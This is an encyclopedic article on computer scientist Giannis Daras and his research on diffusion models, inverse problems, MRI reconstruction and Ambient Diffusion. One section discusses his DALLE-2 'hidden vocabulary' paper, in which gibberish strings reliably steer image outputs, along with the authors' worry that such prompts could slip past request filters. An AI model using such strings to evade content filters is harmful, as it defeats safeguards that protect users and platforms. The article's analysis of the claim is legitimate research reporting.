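# Giannis Daras: career and research on generative models

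## From Athens to the MIT faculty: career, collaborators and honors

Giannis Daras is a Greek computer scientist who studies generative models, which learn from examples to produce new samples of the same kind, such as images or protein structures. He is an assistant professor in the Operations Research and Statistics group at the Sloan School of Management, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Mayor lists him in *Meet the new faculty members joining MIT Sloan in 2026*. Developers usually train generative models on large collections of clean, carefully selected data. Daras works on how to train them when the data are noisy, incomplete or otherwise bad, as is common in medicine and the sciences.

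### Education and posts

Daras studied electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens (NTUA) from 2015 to 2020, according to his *CV*. While a student, he built the department's website on a scholarship, and for a year he was chief technology officer of Ratle, a financial start-up he had co-founded.

His first project of wider use came in 2018, when he took part in Google Summer of Code, a program in which Google pays newcomers to write open-source software. In *Addition of Greek language to Spacy.io* (Daras, 2018), he proposed to add Greek to spaCy, a widely used text-processing library, and to build a classifier that would label Greek passages as positive or negative in attitude. He planned to try the language model on the Greek government's official gazette by having it pick out names and sort documents. In September 2018, a month after the program ended,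 he joined Explosion AI, the company behind spaCy, as a machine learning researcher and stayed for a year.

At spaCy's conference in Berlin, Daras spoke about more efficient forms of attention, the mechanism by which a neural network relates each part of an input to the other parts. His first research papers cover the same subject. The earliest entry in *Giannis Daras*, his page in the computer science bibliography dblp, is a November 2019 preprint on attention in image generators. Alex Dimakis, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, co-wrote it, so the two were working together before Daras began his doctorate there in 2020.

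Daras completed his doctorate in computer science in 2024 under Dimakis's supervision. Dimakis also graduated from NTUA, with a diploma in 2003, and earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2008, according to UT Austin's *Alex Dimakis*. He has since become an adjunct professor at Austin, and *Alexandros (Alex) G. Dimakis*, a profile from the Greek AI research unit Archimedes, lists him at Berkeley.

Daras interned twice at Google during these years, first with Vincent Chu and Abhishek Kumar, then with Peyman Milanfar, Mauricio Delbracio and Hossein Talebi at Google Research in the summer of 2022. The second internship led to a joint paper on diffusion models that September, and Milanfar and Delbracio also co-authored a survey with him two years later. In the fourth year of his doctorate, Daras announced another internship, at NVIDIA.

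He then moved to MIT as a postdoctoral associate in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Antonio Torralba and Costis Daskalakis supervised him there, according to *Giannis Daras*, his official MIT Sloan biography. Several older pages, including some of his own, still list him as a doctoral student or a postdoc.

### Collaborators

Dimakis co-authored every paper that dblp listed for Daras up to April 2024. Dimakis's background is in information theory and coding theory, the mathematics of storing signals and recovering them from damaged or partial records. Such recovery became the main subject of Daras's doctoral work. Jonathan Tamir brought a medical use for signal recovery, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Daras's own publication list includes two MRI papers with Tamir, from 2021 and 2025.

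Adam Klivans began working with Daras when Daras turned to the problem of bad training data. Klivans and Dimakis directed the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning. They jointly supervised the first Ambient Diffusion project, according to Daras's blog post *Ambient Diffusion* (2024). In the resulting paper, *Ambient Diffusion*, Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on pictures with most of their pixels missing. Kulin Shah, the second author, was also at Austin. He led a 2025 paper on whether generative models need to memorize their training examples, with Klivans and Daras among his co-authors.

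Daskalakis works on the theory of computation and its links to game theory and economics. Like Dimakis, he has an undergraduate degree from NTUA and a doctorate from Berkeley (MIT CSAIL, *Costis Daskalakis*). He and Daras had published together since 2022, well before Daras moved to MIT, and he helped extend Ambient Diffusion from missing pixels to random noise.

As a postdoc, Daras began publishing with Torralba, a computer vision researcher. In *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, Daras, Torralba, Klivans and colleagues (2025) trained models on low-quality images that curators normally throw away. Daras shares first authorship of that paper with Adrian Rodriguez-Munoz of MIT. Rodriguez-Munoz is first author and Daras last on a follow-up at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026. Daras is also last author on the 2025 paper that Shah led. The last author of a machine learning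 paper is often the person who directed the project, so this order is consistent with Daras starting to supervise others.

### Honors

MIT Sloan credits Daras with 23 papers at leading machine learning venues, 13 of them as first author. The same figures appear in *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute*, a Simons Foundation seminar notice from when he was a postdoc, so the current totals may be higher.

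Five fellowships supported Daras's doctorate. Four came from foundations with Greek roots. These were the Onassis, Bodossaki and Leventis foundations and the Gerondelis Foundation in Massachusetts, which supports students of Greek origin in the United States. The fifth was UT Austin's Graduate Dean's Prestigious Fellowship.

The University of Michigan nominated Daras as a Rising Star in AI, a distinction for people early in their careers. He also won the Best Contribution Award at the Biomedical and Astronomical Signal Processing (BASP) conference, which covers two fields where researchers must compute images from incomplete measurements, such as those from body scanners and radio telescopes.

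The remaining honors come from NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning. Most authors there present a poster. The organizers mark a small share of papers as spotlights and select a still smaller share for talks, called orals. Daras has two spotlights, including *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, and one oral. MIT Sloan places the spotlights in the top 3.2% and the oral in the top 0.3%.

The oral was for *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for training data. In the usual contest, everyone trains on the same data and competes over the model, but here the training code is fixed and participants compete over the data. They filter a pool of 12.8 billion captioned web images supplied by Gadre and colleagues, or bring in other sources. They then run the standard code to train CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and score the result on 38 test sets. With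 their own best selection, Gadre and colleagues trained a CLIP model that correctly classified 79.2% of the photographs in the ImageNet test without specific training for that test. This was 3.7 percentage points higher than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size, trained with the same procedure and amount of computation.

Daras is the thirteenth of DataComp's 34 authors, so its oral is weak evidence of his individual standing. The spotlight for *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, which has five authors, is better evidence. He also co-authored, with many others, *DataComp-LM* (2024), which applies the same design to language models. These benchmarks are in some tension with his own research, because a DataComp contestant can do well by discarding poor data, whereas Daras looks for ways to keep such data and learn from them.

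Outside the field, Daras is known mostly for a 2022 paper with Dimakis, *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*. They reported that certain gibberish phrases made OpenAI's image generator draw particular things, such as birds, and the paper attracted press attention.

### The ideas behind the research

Most of Daras's work since 2022 concerns diffusion models, generative models that developers train to remove noise. The developers take a clean sample x_0, for instance a photograph written as a long list of pixel values, and add random noise to it:

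x_t = x_0 + σ_t·η

Here η is a list of independent random numbers drawn from the standard bell curve. The noise level σ_t is the standard deviation of the added noise, and t indexes the levels, from no noise to enough to hide the photograph completely. A neural network, the denoiser, takes in x_t and the noise level and estimates x_0. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average squared error of its estimates. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the mean, so a perfectly trained denoiser gives E[x_0 | x_t], the average of all the clean samples that could have produced x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t.

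Suppose a picture has a single pixel, which is equally likely to be dark (−1) or bright (+1). At noise level 1, a random draw of −0.4 turns a bright pixel into 0.6. Given that value, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the original pixel was bright at 77% and the chance that it was dark at 23%. The denoiser's estimate is the weighted average, 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54, a shade of grey that no clean picture in this example has. In a photograph, the same averaging shows up as blur. At noise level 5, a value of 0.6 would carry hardly any information about the pixel, and the estimate would drop to 0.02.

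To generate a sample, a program starts from pure noise and lowers the noise level in steps. At each step it moves the current values part of the way toward the denoiser's estimate. If the noise level falls from 1 to 0.5, the values move halfway, so the pixel goes from 0.60 to 0.57. At the lower noise level, 0.57 is strong evidence for a bright pixel, and the next estimate is 0.98. After a few more steps the pixel settles at +1. Some other random starts end at −1, and over many runs the program produces dark and bright pixels in about the right proportions.

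All of this assumes that the developers have the clean sample, x_0. Without it, they cannot compute the error that training reduces.

That assumption often fails in inverse problems, where the task is to recover a signal from partial or noisy measurements. In *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, Daras, Chung and colleagues (2024) write the measurements as y = A(x) + noise, where A is what the instrument does to the signal x. A may hide some pixels, blur the image or compress it. In MRI, the scanner records the image as a set of spatial frequencies, and a fast scan leaves many of them out, so Daras and colleagues treat faster MRI as a problem of filling in the missing frequencies.

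Many different signals can fit the same measurements. Choosing among them requires a prior, which is information about which signals are likely before any measurement. In the one-pixel picture, the prior was the even odds. If nine pixels in ten were bright, the same value of 0.6 would imply a 97% chance of a bright pixel, and the estimate would rise from 0.54 to 0.94. A diffusion model can supply such a prior for images, and researchers can use one trained model for many inverse problems without retraining it.

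Someone using a prior still has to choose what kind of answer they want. The average has the smallest expected squared error, but it may be a blur that resembles no real signal. Posterior sampling instead draws clean signals in proportion to their probability given the measurements. For the pixel with even prior odds, it returns "bright" in 77% of runs and "dark" in the rest. Each result is a possible clean picture, and the spread across runs measures the uncertainty.

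In the abstract for a talk at MIT CSAIL's *ML Tea* during his postdoc, Daras described a "chicken-egg problem": a good prior would turn poor measurements into clean signals, but training that prior seems to require clean signals. These can be hard to get, since a better MRI scan takes more time in the scanner and astronomers who image black holes have only lossy measurements.

Judging whether a generative model is any good calls for a measure, and for images the usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers run a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-V3, a network trained to recognize objects, which converts each image into a list of numbers called features. For each set they compute the mean μ of the features and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*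 (2026) gives the formula, with r for real and g for generated:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Lower scores are better, and the score is zero when the means and covariances match.

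A score of zero does not guarantee that the two sets are alike. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) gives the example of a bell curve and a flat, box-shaped distribution with the same mean and covariance, which FID cannot tell apart. The same problem arises with the one-pixel picture. Its values, −1 and +1 at even odds, have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as does pure noise at level 1, so if the pixel value were the only feature, a generator that produced only noise would get a perfect score. Real FID uses many features, which makes such an extreme failure unlikely. But its scores sometimes conflict with human judgment and vary with the number of images compared, as *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes. Another weakness directly affects Daras's experiments. Networks trained to recognize objects learn to disregard texture and sharpness, since a blurred picture of a dog still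 shows a dog, but texture and sharpness are what a model trained on blurred or noisy pictures is most likely to get wrong.

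## Doctoral research on inverse problems and on DALLE-2's gibberish prompts

When Daras began his doctorate in 2020, the most realistic image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pits a generator, which makes images, against a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The trained generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image in a single pass.

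In *Your Local GAN* (2019), his first paper on attention, Daras and his co-authors replaced one attention layer of an existing GAN with a sparser one whose connections follow the two-dimensional layout of an image. In *SMYRF* (2020), he and a different team sorted the parts of an input into equal-sized clusters and computed attention only within each cluster. This method also works on models trained without it. By 2021 he had turned to inverse problems.

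### Searching the middle of a generator

A GAN can serve as a prior because it can produce only some images. A generator trained on faces turns nearly every latent code into a face, so anyone who looks for an answer among its outputs will get a face. In 2017 Ashish Bora, Ajil Jalal, Eric Price and Dimakis built a method on this. They took the measurements y, the known measuring process A and a trained generator G, and searched for the latent code z that minimizes

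‖A(G(z)) − y‖

They looked for a generated picture that would have produced the same measurements as the real one. To handle blur instead of missing pixels, they only had to change A.

*Intermediate Layer Optimization for Inverse Problems using Deep Generative Models* (Daras, Dean and colleagues, 2021) addressed a weakness of this method. A latent code has a few hundred values, but a color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about three million, so the generator cannot make most real faces. The search instead returns the nearest face the generator can make, which may look like somebody else.

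Their remedy, Intermediate Layer Optimization (ILO), splits the generator into two parts. G₁ turns the k numbers of the latent code into a longer list of p numbers, and G₂ turns that list into an image. Suppose G₁ outputs two copies of one number, and G₂ draws a face, using the first copy for how far the left eye is open and the second for the right. Every latent code then gives a face with both eyes equally open. But G₂ accepts any two numbers, so setting them directly can produce a wink. Real generators are similar on a larger scale, since G₁ can produce only a small part of the lists that G₂ can turn into images.

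The slack is also a danger, because given a list far from anything G₁ produces, G₂ may match the measured pixels perfectly and fill the missing ones with nonsense. ILO therefore stays close to what G₁ can make. It first uses the 2017 method to find the best latent code, then passes that code through G₁ to get a list of p numbers. It adjusts those numbers to fit the measurements better, keeping the sum of the absolute changes under a set limit (the permitted region is called an ℓ1 ball). This limit allows large changes to a few numbers but not to all of them. Next, ILO looks for the latent code whose output from G₁ is closest to the adjusted list, and begins another round from there. For the face generator StyleGAN-2, which has 18 layers, Daras and colleagues moved the search one layer deeper at a time and allowed larger changes as they went.

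More freedom normally means that more measurements are necessary to pin down the answer. For random linear measurements, Daras and colleagues proved that ILO needs a number that grows in proportion to

k·log(L₁L₂r₁/δ) + K²·log p

Here L₁ and L₂ limit how much each part of the generator can stretch distances, r₁ is the size of the region of latent codes, and δ is an error tolerance. The user picks K, which limits changes in the middle layer. Applying the 2017 analysis directly to the middle layer changes the last term to p·log K. For p = 100,000 and K² = 500, that term is about 311,000, compared with 5,800 for ILO, ignoring constant factors. With enough measurements, the image that fits them best is nearly as close to the truth as any image in the permitted region, apart from an additional error that grows with the square root of p. The theorem assumes that the search finds the best fit, but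 gradient descent, which improves the numbers in small steps, can get stuck before then.

In tests on celebrity portraits with randomly deleted pixels, ILO had about half the reconstruction error of earlier GAN methods when at least 5% of the pixels remained. It produced recognizable likenesses from as few as 1% of the pixels, too few for a person to make out a face. Nearly all the detail in such a picture comes from the prior. In the slides for their conference talk, Daras and colleagues noted that trained generators reflect or amplify the biases of their data, which they listed as a limitation of earlier methods. ILO also beat the other GAN methods on noisy portraits, by a factor of 1.8 at a typical noise level. When the noise was very light, BM3D, a 2006 denoising algorithm that uses no generator, outperformed them all.

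Later work changed the rule that kept the search close to G₁ more than any other part of ILO. *Regularized Training of Intermediate Layers for Generative Models for Inverse Problems* (2022), by other researchers, notes that the public ILO code relied on stopping the search early instead of the ℓ1 limit in the theorem. In *Score-Guided Intermediate Layer Optimization* (2022), Daras, Yuval Dagan, Dimakis and Daskalakis replaced the limit, under which ILO had treated every permitted list as equally likely, with a second generative model trained to learn which lists are likely. This removed some artifacts and unnatural colors and let them draw several answers instead of one. *Integrating Intermediate Layer Optimization and Projected Gradient Descent for Solving Inverse Problems* (2025), which applies the method to diffusion models, reports that choosing where to split the network still took trial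 and error.

### Reconstructing short MRI scans

Daras and colleagues had named medical imaging as a next step for ILO, but they had no generator for high-resolution MRI. Jalal, Arvinte, Daras and colleagues (2021) trained one in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*. They used a close relative of today's diffusion models, with posterior sampling instead of a search for a single best fit.

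Their program starts from random noise and repeats one update many times:

x ← x + η·[f(x) + Aᴴ(y − Ax)/(γ² + σ²)] + √(2η)·ζ

The trained network computes the score f(x), the direction in which the image x becomes more probable under the prior. The score can be calculated from a denoiser's output, since it equals the denoiser's estimate minus x, divided by the square of the noise level. The next term pulls the image toward agreement with the scanner's measurements y. Aᴴ converts the mismatch in frequencies back into an image, σ is the scanner's noise, and γ shrinks toward zero during the run, so the pull gets stronger. The step size is η, and ζ is fresh random noise, so each run ends in a different image.

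If the prior is right, no method can do much better than drawing a random sample from the posterior, and the proof is short. Suppose another algorithm gets within ε of the true image with probability 1 − δ. Given the measurements, a posterior sample has the same distribution as the true image, so it too lies within ε of that algorithm's answer with probability 1 − δ. The sample is therefore within 2ε of the true image with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

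Jalal and colleagues trained the model on 14,539 image slices, all from brain scans of one type, and then tested it on brains, knees and abdomens. To imitate short scans, they took full ones and discarded most of the frequencies. They compared the method mainly with networks trained to convert incomplete scans directly into images. On brains, with the sampling pattern those networks had trained on, the results were close. The networks scored higher on the similarity measure they were trained to maximize, while the new method did better on pixel error and at greater speed-ups. On abdomens, one of the networks, E2E-VarNet, deteriorated badly, but the new method held up, as did another network, MoDL, and an older method with no neural network. On knees, the new method did best at two- and fourfold speed-ups. It also reconstructed a torn meniscus, a knee injury that could not have appeared in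 its training data.

Jalal and colleagues proved that posterior sampling can work even when the prior gives the right kind of image a tiny probability, but their proof covers only random measurements. They note that it cannot extend to MRI's frequency measurements in general, so the evidence that a model trained on brain scans works on knees is experimental. In a small blind comparison, two radiologists and a neuroimaging researcher ranked the method first for knees and level with the others for brains and abdomens.

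In 2021 the method was too slow for clinical use. It took 16 minutes per high-resolution brain scan, while the rival networks took seconds. It also needed complete scans for training. Jalal and colleagues suggested looking for a way to train without them, and Daras later worked on that problem.

### Diffusion with blur

By 2022 diffusion models had overtaken GANs, and Daras spent his second Google internship on whether they could learn to undo something other than random noise. Daras, Delbracio and colleagues (2022), in *Soft Diffusion*, replaced the usual corruption with

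x_t = C_t·x_0 + σ_t·η

where C_t can be any linear operation, such as blurring the image or masking parts of it, and σ_t·η is a small amount of noise. The denoiser h still estimates the clean image, but training minimizes a different error:

‖C_t(h(x_t) − x_0)‖²

The estimate and the true image go through the same blur before they are compared, so errors in the fine detail that the blur removes add little to the network's penalty. Daras and colleagues proved that a model trained with this objective learns the correct score, provided the corruption has a nonzero probability of turning any image into any other. Blur alone does not meet this condition, so they kept some noise.

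Daras and colleagues also developed a new procedure for generating images, the "Momentum Sampler". At each step, it estimates the clean image and blurs the estimate twice, once at the current level and once at the next, lighter level. It adds the difference between these two versions to the current image, and removes the noise in a separate part of the same step. The more obvious procedure of estimating the clean image, blurring the estimate slightly less than before, and repeating gave repetitive faces with little detail and an FID of 27.82. The Momentum Sampler lowered the FID to 1.85.

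That was the best published score for a diffusion model on CelebA-64, a set of small celebrity portraits, but the runner-up had 1.90. A noise-only model with the same architecture and training settings is a more informative comparison, and it scored 3.25 and needed more steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, *Soft Diffusion* reached 3.86, behind the 3.17 of an ordinary diffusion model from 2020. The new objective blurs the images before comparing them, and without that step the FID on faces rose from 1.85 to 5.91. Blur was useful in addition to noise but could not replace it, and the method failed completely with very little noise. Masking worked poorly, with an FID of 12.37 even after 4,096 steps. Daras later reused the idea of corrupting a model's estimate before grading it when he had no clean images at all.

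### The gibberish prompts

The DALLE-2 paper needed no model training and almost no mathematics. DALLE-2 generated pictures from captions, using a diffusion model steered by CLIP's text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of numbers. When asked for a picture containing writing, it usually drew garbled words. In late May 2022 Daras announced on Twitter that these words had meanings, and he and Dimakis posted a short paper in June.

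Daras and Dimakis asked DALLE-2 for a scene with text in it, such as "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles," then transcribed the gibberish in the resulting picture by eye and entered it as a new prompt. "Vicootes" produced images of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", from the same picture, produced birds. Repeating the farmers prompt yielded "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which produced bugs in about half the images and mostly other animals in the rest. When they joined the bird and bug phrases with the word "eating", some of the images showed birds eating bugs. A picture of two whales discussing food contained something like "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", which produced images of seafood.

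Daras and Dimakis guessed that the text encoder represents these strings much as it represents real words, so that the encoding of "Apoploe vesrreaitais" is close to that of "bird". They could not check this because they could only enter prompts and see the resulting pictures. They also wrote that the method often fails, that some strings produce unrelated images, and that finding reliable ones took a lot of experimentation. Daras was bolder on Twitter, where he wrote "DALLE-2 has a secret language". Some of the coverage was equally confident, including The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary*.

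Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, tried the phrases and objected that they did not keep their meanings. Adding "3D render" to the bug phrase produced sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don’t Understand*. Adding "cartoons" produced grandmothers, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*. Hilton's best guess was "random chance", though he conceded that the bird phrase was odd and might work because it looks like a species' Latin name.

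Others developed the Latin idea. In an article carried by ScienceAlert (2022), Aaron Snoswell of Queensland University of Technology pointed out that "Apoploe" resembles Apodidae, the scientific name for the swift family. DALLE-2 split its input into fragments of words, so a made-up word could contain pieces that had often appeared beside pictures of birds in its training data. A Twitter user tested this by taking pieces of the names of two groups of fish, Actinopterygii and Placodermi, and making up the prompt "placoactin knunfidg", which consistently produced pictures of fish. Snoswell also warned that people choose which images to post, and that DALLE-2 produced an image whatever the prompt.

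The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the bird phrase produced images of birds but called its connection to the text in DALLE-2's pictures spurious. The model drew different gibberish every time, and in his view a random string may happen to correspond to some concept.

Chance is hard to rule out without knowing how many strings Daras and Dimakis tried. Suppose that any gibberish string produces bugs in one image in ten, and that each string gets four images. A given string would then produce bugs in at least two of the four only about 5% of the time, but someone who tried 20 strings would have a two-in-three chance of finding one that did. Daras and Dimakis published neither the number of strings they tried nor a comparison with random strings. *DALL·E 2’s Emergent Vocabulary* pointed out that they also did not say how many images they generated for the bird phrase.

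The evidence supports the narrower claim that some meaningless strings had stable effects. Hilton and Bach both accepted this for the bird phrase, and the fish prompt is another example. Such stability is expected, because an encoder turns the same string into the same numbers every time. The evidence that DALLE-2's garbled captions named what was in the picture is much weaker. A prompt about vegetables yielded a word for vegetables but also phrases for birds and bugs, and Daras and Dimakis suggested that the farmers were discussing birds that interfered with their crops. If that counts as a match, many other results would have counted too. For the strings to be words in a language, they would have to keep their meanings in new sentences, and the bug phrase did not. Even the bird phrase sometimes produced flying insects when Daras and Dimakis asked for a different artistic style.

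A fair test would generate images from strings copied from DALLE-2's pictures and from random strings of the same length, then have people label the images without knowing which kind of string produced each one. Nobody can now run this test through OpenAI's ordinary services. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company removed DALLE-2 from its developer API on May 12, 2026, and Notebookcheck (2026) later reported that the last access to DALL-E models in ChatGPT was also ending. The paper went no further than a poster at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022.

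Daras and Dimakis made a safety argument that does not depend on the gibberish being a language. They wrote that wildly unpredictable behavior in a system is a serious concern even when it is rare and occurs only with strange inputs. A few reliable gibberish prompts are enough to show that the system's developers do not fully understand what it responds to. The bird phrase supports this point, since nothing in its spelling would lead a person to expect birds. Daras and Dimakis also worried that such prompts might get past filters on what users may request, though their paper gives no example of that happening.

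## Ambient Diffusion: learning from images with missing pixels or added noise

The 2021 MRI model could reconstruct short scans only because it had trained on complete ones. In 2023, Daras began publishing methods to remove that requirement. They aim to train a model to generate clean images when every training image is damaged in a known way, such as by missing pixels whose locations are known.

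A model can learn what clean images look like without anyone repairing the damaged ones it trains on. Suppose every clean picture has two pixels, either both dark or both bright, and a faulty camera loses each pixel independently half the time. Nobody can repair a picture that has lost both. But about a quarter of the pictures keep both pixels, and in those the two always match, so a large collection still shows what clean pictures look like.

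Dimakis had worked on this problem before Daras came to Austin. *AmbientGAN* (Bora, Price and Dimakis, 2018) trained a GAN by damaging each generated image in the same way as the real data. The GAN's second network then learned to distinguish damaged real images from damaged generated ones. To succeed, the generator must make images that look like the data once they are damaged. For randomly deleted pixels, Bora and colleagues proved that only one distribution of clean images could have produced the damaged data, provided that every pixel has some chance of surviving. Their guarantee requires a number of training images that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so it is of little use for real datasets. Diffusion models have no second network, so they needed a different method.

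### Hiding pixels that the developers still have

The obvious approach is to give the denoiser a damaged picture with noise added and grade it on the surviving pixels. Let A be the mask, a matrix that keeps the surviving pixels and sets the others to zero. Training would then minimize

‖A(h(A, Ax_t, t) − x_0)‖²

where h is the denoiser's estimate. This resembles the objective of *Soft Diffusion*, but here it fails. The network pays no penalty for errors in the missing pixels, so it can fill them with anything.

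In the Ambient Diffusion paper, Daras and colleagues solved this with further corruption. They hid some of the surviving pixels too, which gives a sparser mask Ã, and minimized

‖A(h(Ã, Ãx_t, t) − x_0)‖²

The network receives only the pixels that Ã keeps, but the training loss covers all the pixels that A keeps. If a picture of 100 pixels is missing 80, the program hides 2 of the remaining 20, gives the network the other 18, and computes the loss on all 20. The input doesn't show which 2 of the 82 blank pixels count toward the loss, so the network minimizes its loss by estimating all 82 well.

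Daras and colleagues proved that if the matrix E[AᵀA | Ã] has full rank, the best possible network under this loss computes E[x_0 | Ãx_t, Ã], the average of the clean images consistent with the noisy pixels it receives. For masks, this matrix is diagonal, with one entry per pixel. Each entry is the probability that the pixel counts toward the loss, given which pixels the network receives. Full rank means that no diagonal entry is zero. In the example, the entry is 1 for a visible pixel and 2/82, or about 2.4%, for a blank one.

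In the proof, f is the difference between the network's output and the average it should compute. The expected loss is an unavoidable error plus the average of fᵀ·E[AᵀA | Ã]·f. For masks, this product is the sum of the squared differences at each pixel, each multiplied by the probability that the pixel is included in the loss. If all those probabilities are positive, the sum is zero only when f is zero everywhere. A dead spot that hits the same pixel in every picture would break this condition, because that pixel would never be included in the loss.

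Daras and colleagues usually hid 10% of the surviving pixels, although in theory the share can be arbitrarily small. For faces with 90% of the pixels missing, they raised it to 30%, which left the network with 7% of the picture.

### How good the generated images are

Generating an image requires E[x_0 | x_t], the average clean image given the whole noisy image, but the network was trained almost entirely on partial images and cannot be relied on to handle complete ones. Daras and colleagues approximated this average by picking one random mask, keeping it for the whole run, and treating the network's estimate as if it came from the full image. The hidden pixels then get their average value in the last step, which causes blur when the mask hides a lot. They proved that the network's estimates are sufficient for exact sampling whenever the damaged data determine the clean distribution, but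 they found no practical algorithm for it.

The table gives the FID of models trained from scratch on images of faces and animals at 64 by 64 pixels and on CIFAR-10 photographs at 32 by 32.

| Pixels missing | CelebA-HQ (celebrity faces) | AFHQ (animal faces) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.26 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 20% | 4.18 | 4.47 | 11.70 |
| 60% | 6.08 | 10.11 | 28.88 |
| 80% | 11.19 | 16.78 | 46.27 |
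| 90% | 25.53 | 41.00 | – |

Ambient Diffusion generates faces well until most of the pixels in the training images are missing, but its results on CIFAR-10 worsen as soon as pixels are removed. Daras and colleagues suggest this may be due to the dataset's low resolution. The method still beat AmbientGAN on CIFAR-10 at every level of damage, and a diffusion model trained without further corruption performed very poorly when many pixels were missing. *DiffEM* (2025) has since outperformed Ambient Diffusion on CIFAR-10 with 75% of the pixels deleted, on all four measures used. It trains a model to reconstruct the damaged images, then trains a generator on the reconstructions.

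The network was more impressive at filling in missing pixels. On celebrity faces with 80% of the pixels gone, a single pass gave a little over half the squared error of Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a standard method that took 100 steps and used a model trained on clean faces. Much of this gap may come from measuring squared error, because DPS tries to draw a posterior sample, and even a perfect posterior sample has twice the expected squared error of the posterior mean. But the ambient model also did better on LPIPS, a measure meant to follow human perception. On animal faces the two methods were close, and DPS was often slightly ahead.

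### Training on noisy images

The 2023 method could not handle training images that were noisy to begin with. Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, took up that case. Each training image is now x_n = x_0 + σ_n·η, with a known noise level σ_n. The program can easily add more noise to reach any higher level σ_t, and it can train a network to remove what it added. That only leads back to the noisy training image, however. To get from there to the clean one, they used the relation between score and denoiser known as Tweedie's formula:

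∇ log p_t(x_t) = (E[x_0 | x_t] − x_t) / σ_t²

The left side is the score. (The 2023 paper prints the denominator as σ_t, without the square.) The same x_t is both a clean image with noise of level σ_t and a training image with added noise of level √(σ_t² − σ_n²). Applying the formula to each description gives two expressions for one score, and setting them equal gives

E[x_n | x_t] = α·E[x_0 | x_t] + (1 − α)·x_t, with α = (σ_t² − σ_n²)/σ_t²

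The program can therefore train the denoiser h without clean images by minimizing the noisy-target loss:

‖α·h(x_t, t) + (1 − α)·x_t − x_n‖²

If σ_n = 2 and σ_t = 4, then α = (16 − 4)/16 = 0.75. The program added three quarters of the noise variance, so removing the added noise moves a pixel, on average, three quarters of the way to its clean estimate. If the pixel's value is 10 and the best prediction of its value in the training image is 7, that change of 3 is three quarters of the full change of 4, so the clean estimate is 6.

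As σ_t falls toward σ_n, α falls to zero and the loss stops depending on h. There is nothing to train on below σ_n. Earlier methods stopped generating at σ_n and output the denoiser's blurred estimate.

Daras already had a tool for going lower, which he had built for another purpose. When a diffusion model generates an image, small errors in early steps produce noisy images unlike those it was trained on, and it makes larger errors on these. To limit this drift, Daras, Dimakis and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Diffusion Models*, trained the denoiser to make consistent estimates. They generated images with a process that adds fresh noise at each step, so runs from the same starting point end differently. The denoiser is consistent if its estimate at the start equals the average of the images at the end.

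In the one-pixel picture from the first section, a value of 0.6 at noise level 1 gives an estimate of 0.54. Of many runs from that point, 77% should end bright (+1) and 23% dark (−1), which averages to 0.54. A network that sent 90% of the runs to bright would average 0.80, which is inconsistent with the estimate.

Daras and colleagues proved that a consistent denoiser that is right at one noise level is right at all of them, provided that its implied score really is the gradient of some log probability. The 2024 paper therefore combines two losses. The noisy-target loss teaches the denoiser the levels above σ_n, and a consistency loss extends this to the levels below:

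‖h(x_t′, t′) − E[h(x_t″, t″)]‖²

Here t″ is just below t′, so the program needs only one generating step, and it estimates the loss from two random draws. Training with this loss still took about three times as long.

The proof guarantees samples from the clean distribution, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect training. Noise hides fine detail, so a small error at noise levels above σ_n can correspond to a large one below it. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025, with Daras as last author) acknowledges that training below the data's noise level without clean images hurts performance unless the noisy dataset is massive.

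For their main experiment, Daras and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open image generator, on portraits after adding noise to SDXL's compressed representations of them. The model's FID stayed close to that of a model fine-tuned on clean portraits up to a noise level of 0.85, where 1 is pure noise. Without the consistency loss, the generated images became blurrier as the noise level rose. These results are weaker evidence than training from scratch would provide, because SDXL could already generate sharp faces before fine-tuning. In preliminary tests with fewer than 100 images, the noisy-target loss did not work at all.

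### Learning from incomplete MRI scans

For some kinds of MRI, complete training scans do not exist. For example, when doctors follow a contrast agent through the body, the image changes before the scanner can record every frequency. Aali, Kumar and colleagues (2024) adapted Ambient Diffusion to this setting in *Ambient Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, on which Daras shares first authorship with Asad Aali.

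An MRI scan at acceleration factor R records one in R of the frequencies, skipping whole lines rather than scattered points. Aali and colleagues corrupted the scans further by deleting more lines until the factor was R + 1. For scans recorded at R = 2, the network received versions at R = 3 and was scored on the frequencies available at R = 2. Aali and colleagues proved that the full-rank condition still holds when several receiver coils record the scan, as in modern machines. They trained on 10,000 brain slices from complete scans, deleting the lines afterwards so that they could compare the results with the originals.

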